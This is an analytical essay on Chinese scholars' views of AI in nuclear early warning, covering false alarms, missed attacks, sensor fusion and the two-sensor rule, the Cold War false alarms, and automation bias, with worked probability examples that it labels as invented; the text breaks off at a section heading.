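# Chinese experts on false alarms, spoofing and shortened decision time in AI-assisted nuclear warning

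## How nuclear warning works and which Chinese experts write about its risks

Nuclear warning is the detection and assessment of a possible nuclear attack before warheads land. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that connect a country's leaders to its sensors and nuclear forces. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first warning networks during the Cold War, and both had false alarms. China took up nuclear warning later. It tested its first bomb in 1964, kept a small arsenal for decades and relied on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. That strategy depends more on missiles that can survive an attack than on fast sensors.

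China now has its own warning satellites and large radars, and its military researchers are studying how artificial intelligence could use the data. Several Chinese scholars think combining AI with these warning systems is dangerous. They argue that AI could raise false alarms, that officers could trust its output too readily, that an adversary could feed it false signals, and that leaders could have less time to decide. These four arguments concern particular points in the sequence from a missile launch to a leader's order.

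### From plume to order

Satellites give the first notice of a ballistic missile launch. Their infrared sensors, in high orbit, can detect the hot plume from the missile's engines, which burn for only the first few minutes of flight. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, so a quick alert comes with most of the flight remaining. The most specific public figures for China come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual assessment for Congress. According to the report, Chinese satellites can "reportedly" detect an incoming ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and the alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. China put two more satellites of this type, known as TJS or Huoyan-1, into geosynchronous orbit in 2024 and early 2025. The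 department describes their infrared payloads only as "likely", so their purpose is partly inferred.

When the engines cut out, the plume disappears and the missile coasts through space. Large phased-array radars on the ground, which steer their beams electronically, then take over. They can detect an object thousands of kilometres away, and a computer uses successive echoes to calculate its trajectory and probable point of impact. Radar detects the missile later than satellites do because the curve of the Earth hides it until it has climbed high enough or come close enough.

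Analysts in a warning centre then interpret the data. A plume may come from a space rocket or a missile test rather than an attack, so they consider the number of objects, their direction of flight and the current political situation. They pass an assessment to leaders, who confer and, if they decide to launch, send an order to the missile crews over protected communications. Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, cites the nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang's view that China's NC3 is highly centralised and that its designers cared more about preventing mistaken launches than about guaranteeing that an order gets through.

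Some states follow a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone treats it as real. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe the American version, which relies mainly on infrared satellites and radar installations. The rule works because the two kinds of sensor fail for different reasons. Sunlight reflected off high cloud can look like a missile's plume to an infrared sensor, but radar would detect no missile. A fault in a radar's software can create a false track, but infrared satellites would have detected no heat where the track begins. China has both kinds of sensor and so could apply the rule, but whether it does is disputed.

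Double confirmation is far harder for cruise missiles and bombers than for ballistic missiles, because they give off much weaker heat and do not follow predictable arcs. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), nonetheless includes ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft in "strategic early warning". Richter and Tom find that PLA writers discuss detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft for the purpose of air and missile defence, and conclude that the aim is probably not to launch nuclear weapons on such a warning.

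### False alarms, missed attacks and misjudgments

A false alarm (虚警), or false positive, is a warning of attack when there is none. A missed attack (漏警), or false negative, is a real attack that the warning system fails to report. Both are system errors and are, in principle, countable.

Misjudgment (误判) occurs when people reach a wrong conclusion about an event or an adversary's intention, whether or not a sensor erred. In September 2024, China fired an unarmed ICBM from northern Hainan about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Beijing told the United States, France and some other governments beforehand but did not tell Japan or the Philippines. A sensor that detected the missile would have been working correctly, but an officer who had not received the notice could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from its data.

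Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who wrote in the *Global Times* in 2022 that once a Tomahawk cruise missile is in the air, it is virtually impossible to tell whether it carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Xiao Qian (肖茜), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), sees a similar problem with AI itself. She argues that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments will find it harder to tell a technical failure from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack, and that this ambiguity can itself be destabilising in a crisis. She makes this argument in 肖, 孙 and colleagues' *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) (roughly, "AI in China and the United States: development, application and governance"), a collection of essays in Chinese published in June 2026.

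The damage from a false alarm depends on how a state plans to respond to a warning. Launch on warning means launching in response to a detected attack before the incoming warheads explode. The alternative is to wait out the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survive.

| What happens | Launch on warning | Waiting out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, and leaders believe it | Missiles leave for a country that has not attacked, and nobody can call them back | No warheads arrive, and the error comes to light within the hour |
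| Missed attack | The state retaliates with what survives | The state retaliates with what survives |
| Real attack, correctly reported | Missiles leave before the enemy's warheads can destroy them | The state retaliates with what survives |

In the middle row, a state that plans to launch on warning misses an attack and is left in the same position as a state that always meant to wait. It loses the missiles it would have fired in time, which may be many, but it can still retaliate if some of its forces are hard to find. A state that launches on a false alarm has no such fallback, because it has started the nuclear war that its arsenal exists to deter.

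Suppose, using invented numbers, that one false alarm every ten years reaches a state's leaders, and that each time there is a 1 in 100 chance that they believe it and launch. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, per year, and about 5 per cent over fifty years. For a state that launches only after a nuclear explosion on its territory, the 1 in 100 chance falls to practically zero, even if its sensors are identical, because a false alarm involves no explosion.

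A government that waits after a false alarm may still believe it is under threat and disperse its mobile missiles or raise its alert level, which the other side will notice. Niu describes three routes to inadvertent nuclear war between China and the United States, taken from Wu Riqiang. In the first, American conventional strikes hit Chinese systems that serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and Beijing concludes that Washington is disarming it. The second is accidental or unauthorised use, in which a theatre commander with pre-delegated authority acts on bad information or, if China has adopted launch on warning, a false alert starts the escalation. In the third, China mobilises its forces to show resolve in a crisis, Washington misreads the signal, and the United States strikes first to limit the damage to itself. Only the launch-on-warning version of the second route requires a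 false alert, but the third could also start with one, because fear of attack affects a government's alert level in the same way whether or not the missiles are real.

### No first use and the early warning counterstrike

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it has repeated the pledge ever since. In 1994 it proposed a draft no-first-use treaty to the other nuclear powers and signed a joint statement with Russia in which the two promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. Niu, a scholar at Tsinghua's Department of International Relations, treats this record as evidence of consistency and argues that Beijing has made breaking the pledge more damaging for itself by advertising it so widely.

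China's no-first-use pledge is easier to reconcile with a plan to wait out an attack than with launching on warning. The Chinese term for such a launch is early warning counterstrike (预警反击), meaning a retaliatory launch after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads detonate. This keeps the pledge only if the warning is true, because after a false alarm China would have used nuclear weapons first, even if its leaders sincerely believed they were retaliating. Under such a posture, whether China keeps its pledge depends on the error rate of its satellites and radars, and of any software that interprets their data.

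The Department of Defense likens the early warning counterstrike to launch on warning and assesses that China "probably made progress" towards the capability in 2024. Its evidence includes satellites that supply the first alert and radars that "probably can corroborate" it and add data, which would probably let a command authority launch before the incoming warheads explode. In December 2024 the PLA fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre into western China, as such a counterstrike would require. China has also likely loaded more than 100 silos in its three new silo fields with solid-fuel DF-31-class missiles, which the department considers "very likely" to be intended for early warning counterstrike. Missiles in silos gain more from an early launch than truck-mounted missiles, which can hide, because silo locations are known.

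In that assessment, the department expects China to keep refining the capability and training on it for the rest of the decade, but does not claim that China has finished it or adopted it as standing policy. The assessment also comes from a rival military, and much of the underlying intelligence remains secret. The Chinese government has offered little in response. The Edge Singapore reported that Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not directly comment on the details. He accused Washington of seeking a pretext for upgrading its own arsenal and said that China keeps its nuclear strength at the "minimum level required by national security".

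Chinese sources give mixed evidence on whether China would launch on warning. The government's 2015 defence white paper gave priority to strategic early warning and rapid response. The 2020 textbook treats high alert for land-based missiles as a requirement of a mature nuclear force and, in Richter and Tom's reading, hardly mentions false alarms. But according to Niu, Chinese experts at an unofficial US–China dialogue in Shanghai in March 2024 argued that China has become less likely to launch on warning because its arsenal has grown, and only a state with a very small and vulnerable arsenal is drawn to that posture. The U.S. Department of Defense estimates that China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

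This argument is partly right, since a bigger force leaves more survivors and so eases some of the pressure to decide within the first half hour, but it doesn't hold as a general rule. The United States and the Soviet Union both prepared to launch on warning when they had thousands of warheads, in large part because so many of them were in silos. The experts' argument and the Pentagon's could also both be right, because a government can build the means to launch on warning without deciding to rely on them. Whether it relies on them matters greatly for the risk of a false alarm, but outsiders cannot observe this directly.

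### Where AI could enter the chain

In 2022 Han Hongtao wrote in the Chinese journal *National Defence Technology* that the major nuclear states had not yet explicitly pushed AI into their nuclear forces, but that machine learning could in future reach every part of them, from early warning to missile defence. Su and Yuan (2023) reproduce the passage in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, which contains long extracts from Chinese authors with English translations. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) writes that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). AI could be used at five points in the warning chain.

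The earliest step is filtering raw signals. Infrared satellites pick up a lot of heat that doesn't come from missiles, and the system has to discard it. Richter and Tom list several Chinese technical studies on this problem, including a 2020 review of ways to suppress false alarms in infrared satellites, written by researchers with ties to the PLA and its Air Force Early Warning Academy. In a 2021 paper, three other researchers proposed combining several successive scans within a "prediction gate", the patch of sky where a real object should appear next. This helps because a missile, unlike random noise, keeps appearing along a plausible path. None of this strictly requires AI, but machine learning does well at tasks like separating signal from clutter. If the filter mistakenly discards a missile's plume, analysts later in the process may never learn of the error because they won't see the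 plume.

Once a sensor is tracking an object, a model can compare its brightness, speed or radar echo with known examples and classify it as a warhead, a decoy, a spent rocket stage or a satellite. The label is probabilistic, and there are no real examples of nuclear attacks to learn from. Chinese specialists recognise the general problem. In a passage on command and decision-making systems, translated by Su and Yuan, one author complains of small samples and a lack of labels showing which judgments were correct.

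Sensor fusion combines the readings of several instruments into a single estimate. Authors associated with the PLA's Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang have worked on fusing data from many sensors to make ballistic missile recognition faster and more automatic, and other PLA-affiliated authors have used AI-assisted models to produce one combined output. Fusion can average out the noise in any one sensor and keep working if one fails. But it conflicts with dual phenomenology, because an officer who receives a single high-confidence result may no longer be able to tell whether satellite and radar each detected the missile or whether the result rests mostly on one of them.

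Attack assessment turns tracks into a judgment about what is happening. Han writes that machine learning could cross-check intelligence from different sources, so that officers would recognise an actual or possible nuclear attack sooner and with fewer mistakes. Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors made much the same point in 2020, adding that AI could predict where an enemy might deploy its nuclear weapons. Software at this stage draws on much more than missile tracks. It may use intelligence on an adversary's production, deployments and exercises, and its output is closer to a statement about intentions.

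The last place is the preparation of options for leaders. Chinese military analysts have studied Deep Green, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, whose name plays on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. (Su and Yuan's English text calls them "Dark Green" and "Dark Blue".) The software was meant to predict an opponent's moves and generate several plans, so that the commander could choose among them without working through the details of each. Deep Green was for conventional ground warfare. In a nuclear counterpart, a human leader would still make the choice, but the software would determine which options the leader saw.

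This is why the principle that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Xi Jinping and Joe Biden endorsed in November 2024, leaves so much unresolved. In the collection by 肖 and colleagues, Qi Haotian (祁昊天) of Peking University argues that the hard problem is the "nesting" of AI at every stage of a complicated loop of people and machines, rather than a machine making the launch decision. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao (孙成昊) of CISS calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and adds that the two countries should also consider its possible benefits there.

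### The Chinese writers and what they can know

CISS is the institution foreign readers will encounter most often. Tsinghua University founded it in November 2018, and since October 2019 it has held 14 meetings on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. These are "track-two" talks, in which scholars and former officials meet without negotiating for their governments. Each side has also published three glossaries of AI terms to help the two understand each other's usage. CISS does commissioned research for the Foreign Ministry and other ministries, which gives its scholars access to government and may also give them reason to be tactful. Zhou Bo, a CISS fellow and retired PLA senior colonel, argued in 2024 that false alarms become more likely if all the major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom interpret this as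 indirect criticism of China's posture as well as Washington's.

Other authors work outside Tsinghua. The China Institute of International Studies in Beijing is the Foreign Ministry's think tank. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies publish the journal *Global Review*, in which Zhang Dongdong wrote in 2022 about military AI and global strategic stability. Yuan cites him on the "black box" problem, which is that neither side can reconstruct why the other's system reached its conclusion. In 2025 the journal published an article by Ding Yi and Fudan University's Jiang Tianjiao on what American military AI means for stability between China and the United States.

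The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the PLA and publishes *National Defence Technology*, where Han's article appeared. In July 2021, an expert writing in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. But the newspaper publishes differing views, and a year later it ran a piece calling for faster integration of AI into command and decision-making.

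The scholars also disagree among themselves about how AI will affect nuclear deterrence. Some of those cited by Su and Yuan expect AI to undermine it by exposing hidden missiles. Others expect AI to matter mainly in conventional war and to leave the nuclear balance much as it is. However, Su and Yuan find broad agreement among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should stay in a supporting role at the strategic level and that humans should make the final decision.

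All of this is expert opinion in open sources. Scholars at CISS or Fudan do not set Chinese nuclear doctrine and probably have no access to the warning system. The official texts are less detailed than the scholarship. China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for human control over "relevant weapon systems" but does not explicitly mention nuclear ones. When an engineer at a PLA institute publishes a fusion algorithm, the paper shows that someone in the military is working on fusion, but not whether the algorithm runs in a command centre. Richter and Tom, who rely heavily on such technical papers, accept that they cannot judge with high confidence which safeguards China requires.

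Secrecy also affects what Chinese experts write about. Su and Yuan observe that Chinese discussions of AI in nuclear command remain focused on China's competitors, so an author who describes the dangers of automated warning is usually writing, at least explicitly, about another country's system. Readers have to guess whether the author also means China's. Niu's article does deal with China directly, but it leaves out technical failure and covers only the risks that arise between governments.

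Some of the Chinese writing also draws on Western work. Su and Yuan point out that a list of nuclear uses for AI, published in 2020 by two PLA analysts, Wen Lihao and Long Kun, follows a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. A warning that appears in both Chinese and Western writing may therefore come from a single source.

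## False alarms and missed attacks

Chinese scholars who expect AI to cause more false alarms seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but the same three claims recur in their work. The first is that a model meant to recognise a nuclear missile attack must learn from little data, because nobody has ever recorded one. The second is that false alarms tend to come from unusual events, which such limited data will not include. The third is that people will struggle to stop a wrong alert in time once it enters an automated chain. If all three claims are right, AI would raise more false alarms, and more of them would reach a country's leaders.

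### Thin data, odd events and alerts that are hard to stop

Chinese engineers say they lack data. In 2022, Zhao Wei and two co-authors complained of small samples and missing labels in command systems. In the same passage, which Su and Yuan translate, they wrote that nobody had yet tested threat-assessment algorithms on real combat data, and that AI working with incomplete information was far worse than a person at telling a true picture from a false one. Alex Lewis Richter, in a June 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, cites a Chinese observer who applies the point to nuclear weapons. The observer says that because relevant data points are few and access to them is limited, models are likely to give unreliable outputs that could lead to failures in sensitive systems.

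The claim that data is scarce is weak for the filters on a satellite feed but strong for attack assessment. A model that has to recognise a rocket plume can learn from plenty of real examples, because there are hundreds of space launches a year, as well as missile tests and the conventional ballistic missiles fired in recent wars. A model that has to decide whether a group of tracks is the start of a nuclear war has no real examples to show how many missiles a first strike would contain, where they would come from or what would have happened in the week before.

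Zhao's group proposes filling the gap with online war games, which could generate large samples of training data. A model can learn a good deal about trajectories from simulated attacks, since trajectories follow physical laws, but all it can learn about an enemy's plan is what the game's designers already believed.

AI models also have difficulty with unusual events. A model classifies new inputs by their resemblance to its training examples. When an input resembles none of them, many models still assign it to a category, sometimes with a high confidence score. In a 2021 article that Su and Yuan also excerpt, Xu Jing and two colleagues warn that AI may be less accurate than people at distinguishing a threat from an anomaly in the system itself. Engineers can add each unusual event to the training data after it happens, but this doesn't help the model classify the next event that is unlike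 its training examples.

Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing wrote in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* (情报杂志) in June 2021 that many countries have partly automated their nuclear warning, command and missile targeting. They argue that intelligent early warning makes it "difficult to effectively intervene and prevent false alarms", in Su and Yuan's English translation. The Chinese wording is a little narrower and means that wrong alerts are hard to interrupt and stop. Chen, Ge and Song conclude that the risk of both false alarms and misjudgment will rise greatly.

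That conclusion conflates how often wrong alerts occur with how hard they are to stop. An alert that people cannot stop is more dangerous, but not more frequent. The translated extract doesn't explain why intelligent warning would produce more wrong alerts or why they would be hard to stop. A plausible reason for the difficulty in stopping them is that each stage of an automated chain takes the previous stage's output as its input. By the time an officer reads "attack", a filter, a classifier and a fusion program may each have discarded information about the uncertainty of the original signal, which the officer would need to reconstruct within minutes.

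In the same extract, the three authors call AI-enabled collection and processing the only way for the major nuclear states to modernise their nuclear intelligence work. They expect this to happen and warn about its risks, but they do not want nuclear powers to avoid AI.

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live warning computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack. Screens there and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet strike on its way. Fighters took off and missile crews went to a higher state of alert. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a missile.

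Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, displays at American command posts again showed incoming missiles, this time in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's computers tested their link to the command posts by constantly sending messages that gave the number of missiles as zero, and a faulty 46-cent chip had begun replacing the zeros with other digits. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

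In the most famous case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike was unlikely to begin with five missiles and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. The Irregular Warfare Center, a U.S. Defense Department body, says that the alert registered at the system's highest level of confidence and that a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" had Petrov passed it on. The second claim is too strong, because Petrov did not control any missiles and his superiors would have had radar reports to consult before they decided. But he did stop a false report at the point in the warning chain where it was easiest to stop.

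For AI, it matters whether a false alarm comes from the sensors or from the computers that process their data. In 1983 the satellites reported missiles that did not exist, and a radar looking for them would have found none. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked correctly, but the computers handling their data produced false warnings. A second kind of sensor would not have helped in those two cases if its reports had passed through the same faulty equipment. The alarms ended because officers could check what each sensor had detected instead of relying on the display.

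An AI program that checked whether successive reports were consistent would probably have detected the 1980 error, because the reported number of missiles kept changing in a way that would be impossible in a real attack. The 1979 alarm would have been much harder to catch. Someone had written the exercise data to look like a Soviet attack, so a model trained on simulated attacks would have matched it closely. This is a problem for the proposal to use war games to make up for missing data.

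The alarms of 1980 and 1983 support the argument against automated nuclear retaliation that the *PLA Daily* published on 20 July 2021. A broken chip caused the June 1980 alarm, and the weather caused the one in September 1983. A machine that launched missiles whenever the display showed an attack would have launched them both times.

They are less useful as evidence about AI in warning. Neither system used machine learning, and the newspaper's argument, as Richter and Tom describe it, is about taking people out of the decision to retaliate. A state can reject automated retaliation and still let software filter, classify and fuse everything its officers see. The argument counts against AI in warning only if one also accepts the claim by Chen, Ge and Song that wrong alerts from intelligent systems are hard to stop. The history gives that claim some support, since in both American cases people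 stopped the alarm by checking the separate sensors. But there are very few cases, all from other countries, and no comparable Chinese incident is publicly known.

### What a better filter and a second sensor would each achieve

Suppose a country's satellites register 10,000 ambiguous events a year, and its warning system wrongly reports 1 in 10,000 of them as an attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system would detect 99 per cent of real attacks. These figures are invented, and nobody outside a few governments knows the true ones.

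On average this system raises one false alarm a year (10,000 × 1/10,000) and 0.00099 real ones (1/1,000 × 0.99). The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.00099 divided by 1.00099, or about 0.1 per cent. The chance is this low, even though the system misjudges only one harmless event in 10,000 and would detect 99 per cent of attacks, because harmless events are so much more common than attacks.

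If AI cut the filter's false alarm rate tenfold, to 1 event in 100,000, there would be one false alarm every ten years, and an alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. This would be a large improvement for the officers on duty and for anyone worried about how often a country goes on alert, but a leader who launched on such an alarm would still be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

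Adding a second sensor has a far greater effect. Suppose the country adds radar with the same error rates and treats an attack as real only if both sensors report it. If the two sensors err independently, a harmless event will trigger both only once in 100 million times, which means one false alarm in 10,000 years. The chance that an alarm is real rises to about 91 per cent.

| Arrangement | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of missing an attack |
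|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenfold better filter | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, both must agree, errors independent | 0.0001 | 91% | 2% |
| Two sensors, both must agree, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 0.01 | 9% | 2% |

The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the errors being independent. If 1 in 100 of the satellites' false alarms also appears on the radar, there is a false alarm once a century, and the chance that an alarm is real falls from 91 to about 9 per cent. Shared errors can also come from outside the sensors. Two feeds that pass through one computer can share its faults, as in 1980, and two AI models trained on the same simulated attacks may fail in the same cases. Improving each model tenfold could still make the whole system worse if it also made their errors slightly more alike.

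The figures also change in a crisis. If the chance of an attack in a given week is 1 in 100, and the single sensor keeps its original filter, about 190 ambiguous events occur that week, the expected number of false alarms is 0.019, and an alarm has about a 34 per cent chance of being real. Leaders would have good reason to take an alarm far more seriously than in peacetime, but it would still be false about two times in three. False alarms are therefore most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders have the most reason to believe them. Crises also produce more ambiguous events, because both sides move missiles and hold exercises, and this would lower the 34 per cent figure.

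### The Chinese case that AI would reduce false alarms

Chinese experts have also argued that AI could reduce false alarms, contrary to what Chen, Ge and Song fear. Richter cites a 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence* for the argument that AI could screen incoming data quickly, improve its quality and separate real warnings from false ones, which would also leave leaders more time. Chen, Ge and Song published in the same journal that year, so the two citations may refer to a single article. If so, Chen, Ge and Song both warned about false alarms and argued that AI could reduce them.

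*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Lora Saalman's 2026 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives two examples of Chinese optimism about AI. A 2022 article by a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argues that AI could make early warning and detection more reliable and so reduce misjudgment. A report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng for Tsinghua's CISS argues that better reconnaissance would give decision-makers more credible information when nuclear states distrust each other. Su and Yuan quote what appears to be the same report as an example of pessimism, because it also warns that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI. In a 2020 article, Wu Xiaolong and his co-authors expected AI to identify nuclear attacks faster and more accurately, but also wrote that its unpredictability would increase the probability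 of accidents. Classifying these writers as optimists or pessimists therefore says little about their views. Most of them think AI would do better on ordinary events but might fail badly on unusual ones.

Western institutes say much the same. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) predicts that AI in early warning will find patterns faster than people can but may also report an attack when there is none. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that relying more on AI may create risks of missed attacks as well as false alarms.

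The optimists can point to engineering research. In 2019, Li Wenjie and colleagues at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy published a study of the radiation given off by objects in space that cause false alarms on infrared satellites. They aimed to provide a basis for technology that could identify each source. Li was also the lead author of the 2020 review of suppression methods. This research programme has run for some years, which counts against any suggestion that the Chinese military has ignored the problem.

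In 2021, Liu Hongliang and two co-authors instead combined several scans within a prediction gate. To use invented numbers, if noise lights up any one pixel in 1 scan out of 1,000 and the gate covers ten pixels, the chance that a first random hit is followed by another inside the gate on the next scan is about 1 in 100. The chance of hits on both of the next two scans is about 1 in 10,000, so requiring both would remove nearly all the noise tracks but delay detection, perhaps by some seconds.

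The calculation works because noise in one scan is independent of noise in the next. But sunlight on a cloud can stay bright from scan to scan and drift slowly, so it can pass a test for persistence. Recognizing it requires the kind of knowledge about sources that Li's group was collecting. Neither the calculation nor the group's work addresses faults further down the warning chain, like those of 1979 and 1980.

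The main difficulty for the optimists is proving that a system is as reliable as they claim. Suppose an engineer claims to have the tenfold better filter from the example above, with one error in 100,000 events. To be 95 per cent confident of that figure, she would need about 300,000 ambiguous events without a single false alarm, which at 10,000 a year would take 30 years. Replaying old recordings would shorten the wait, but only for the kinds of event they contain. The 99 per cent detection rate is even harder to prove, because no one can test it against a real attack. A navy or an air force can learn from its own mistakes which systems to trust, but the operators of a nuclear warning system will hopefully never have enough cases to do so.

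### Fear of missing an attack

Engineers can nearly always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In the example above, requiring both sensors to agree raises the chance of missing an attack from 1 to about 2 per cent. A rule that raised an alarm if either sensor reported a missile would miss only 1 attack in 10,000, but it would produce two false alarms a year. A country's choice between these rules depends on which mistake it fears more.

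Evidence from 2018 indicated that Chinese military engineers feared missing an attack. *Fear of False Negatives*, Saalman's article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy from universities, defence companies and military institutes. According to Richter and Tom's summary, she found that the Chinese authors, unlike American military analysts, were mainly looking for ways to avoid false negatives, or missed attacks.

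Saalman explained why in an interview with Gady (2018) that November, *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*. She said Chinese planners had long worried that a new foreign technology or a precision strike could catch the country off guard before it could respond. She linked this worry to China's habit of answering each new American or Russian system with one of its own, such as its hypersonic glide vehicle. She said planners also recognised the danger of a false positive caused by false information entering their systems, and she saw this as part of the reason for China's interest in quantum encryption.

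The worry made sense for China at the time, because a state with a small arsenal that failed to notice a disarming strike might have had little left to retaliate with. But the comparison of postures in the previous section suggests that a state that intends to wait out an attack has less reason to worry about missing one, because its plan does not depend on timely warning. Fear of missed attacks is strongest in states that have vulnerable weapons or plan to launch early.

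The 2018 study is now mainly of historical value. Saalman called it preliminary. It covered military AI in general, most of which has nothing to do with nuclear warning, and she found fairly conservative improvements to existing equipment. An engineer writing about a tracking algorithm for an air-defence radar will naturally worry about the aircraft it fails to detect. The study also came before China filled its new silo fields and launched its recent warning satellites, and before the current generation of AI.

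Saalman's later work gives a more mixed picture. Her 2026 survey reports that some Chinese experts now worry that AI could cause escalation, weaken deterrence and lead to the use or misuse of nuclear weapons, while others expect it to reduce misjudgment. Official priorities have changed less. China's arms control white paper of November 2025, which Saalman quotes, says the country is building up "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", capabilities a government would want if it feared acting too late.

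Richter and Tom found a small piece of evidence that points the same way. In November 2025, a National Defense University publication praised the director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy for removing security measures that slowed command and control. This concerns one official's work on command procedures and is not direct evidence of how sensitive the warning sensors are. But Richter and Tom are right to note it, because militaries don't usually celebrate the removal of a safeguard.

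### Whether sensor fusion defeats the two-sensor rule

Dual phenomenology is the strongest protection in the worked example, but Richter and Tom argue that Chinese research on sensor fusion weakens it. Operators who are short of time may act on a combined result without checking whether two separate systems agree.

The mechanism is real, and the invented figures used earlier show how badly it could go wrong. Imagine that the satellites report an attack and the radar, which should be able to detect it, reports nothing. An attack would produce this combination about 1 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.01), and a harmless event about 0.01 per cent of the time. The combination is therefore about 99 times more likely in an attack than in a harmless event. To turn that ratio into a probability, a fusion model also needs an estimate of how common attacks are. The record contains no real attacks, so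 suppose that the model's designers trained it on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. The model would then report an attack with 99 per cent confidence.

At the example's true frequency of one attack for every 10 million harmless events, the probability that the alarm is real is about 1 in 100,000. An officer following dual phenomenology would have rejected the alarm at once because the radar had detected nothing, but an officer who sees "99 per cent" on the fused display may not know that.

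The example also shows that fusion need not do this. Designers could supply a realistic figure for how rare attacks are, or have the display keep the two readings side by side. The two-sensor rule is itself a simple form of fusion, since it accepts an attack warning only when both sensors separately indicate an attack. The problem arises when a program merges the measurements before anyone has assessed each sensor's data separately. Whether fusion weakens the rule therefore depends on the design, and published algorithms seldom show whether it does.

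Richter and Tom accept most of this. They write that fusing data "does not necessarily mean" that China lacks dual phenomenology requirements, and they do not claim high confidence. In their summary, however, they make a stronger claim, that China's early warning counterstrike posture "likely lacks" such safeguards.

The evidence for that "likely" is thin. Some of it consists of papers from 2017, 2018 and the early 2020s on recognising ballistic missile targets. Target recognition matters greatly in missile defence, because an interceptor has to distinguish a warhead from decoys and debris to hit it. A country could fuse its sensors completely for that purpose and still require two separate confirmations before launching a nuclear weapon. The rest of the evidence is mostly that Chinese journals publish little about political or procedural safeguards. But engineering journals publish algorithms,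 and states keep their launch procedures secret, so the journals would probably contain little about safeguards whether or not China required two confirmations.

Richter and Tom's argument is stronger on what Chinese researchers appear to want. The researchers they cite present sensor fusion as a way to make recognition faster and more accurate, and some Chinese analysts hope that AI will reduce false alarms without slowing the response. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite's report takes time, so a military that wants to respond quickly has a constant incentive to treat one good fused result as enough. This evidence fits Richter and Tom's more cautious conclusion, that robust dual phenomenology is not currently a strategic priority for China, better than it fits the claim in their summary.

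China's growing range of sensors makes the problem harder to see. Besides its warning satellites, China is believed to be developing over-the-horizon radars, anti-stealth radars and radars for detecting low-flying cruise missiles. Saalman cites a 2024 report on these developments for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a U.S. Air Force research centre. Under dual phenomenology, several radars that agree count as only one kind of evidence, because the same software fault or type of interference could mislead them all. A picture fused from all these sensors might still seem to have many confirmations.

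Richter and Tom list three signs that would change their minds: evidence that fused results serve only as advice and not as the basis for nuclear use, the appearance of "dual algorithms" (AI models that each receive data from one type of sensor and assess an attack separately), and more discussion of false alarms by political leaders. They found few such signs in Chinese journals. Dual algorithms would be the most informative sign, since a speech about false alarms is easy to give and a system that is advisory on paper may not stay so in a crisis. Even then, somebody would have to check that the two models had not been trained on the same simulated war.

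## Automation bias: when people trust the machine's assessment

American officers stopped the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking for themselves what the satellites and radars had detected. Some Chinese and Western experts fear that officers would be less likely to do this if an AI system had already assessed the data. This problem is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, explicitly includes in its definition cases where people follow the machine even when other evidence contradicts it.

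Psychologists distinguish between errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine has not pointed it out. Automation bias can cause both. In nuclear warning, an error of commission means believing a false alarm, and an error of omission means missing an attack. Chinese writers on nuclear risk worry mainly about errors of commission.

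### Automation bias, machine error and justified trust

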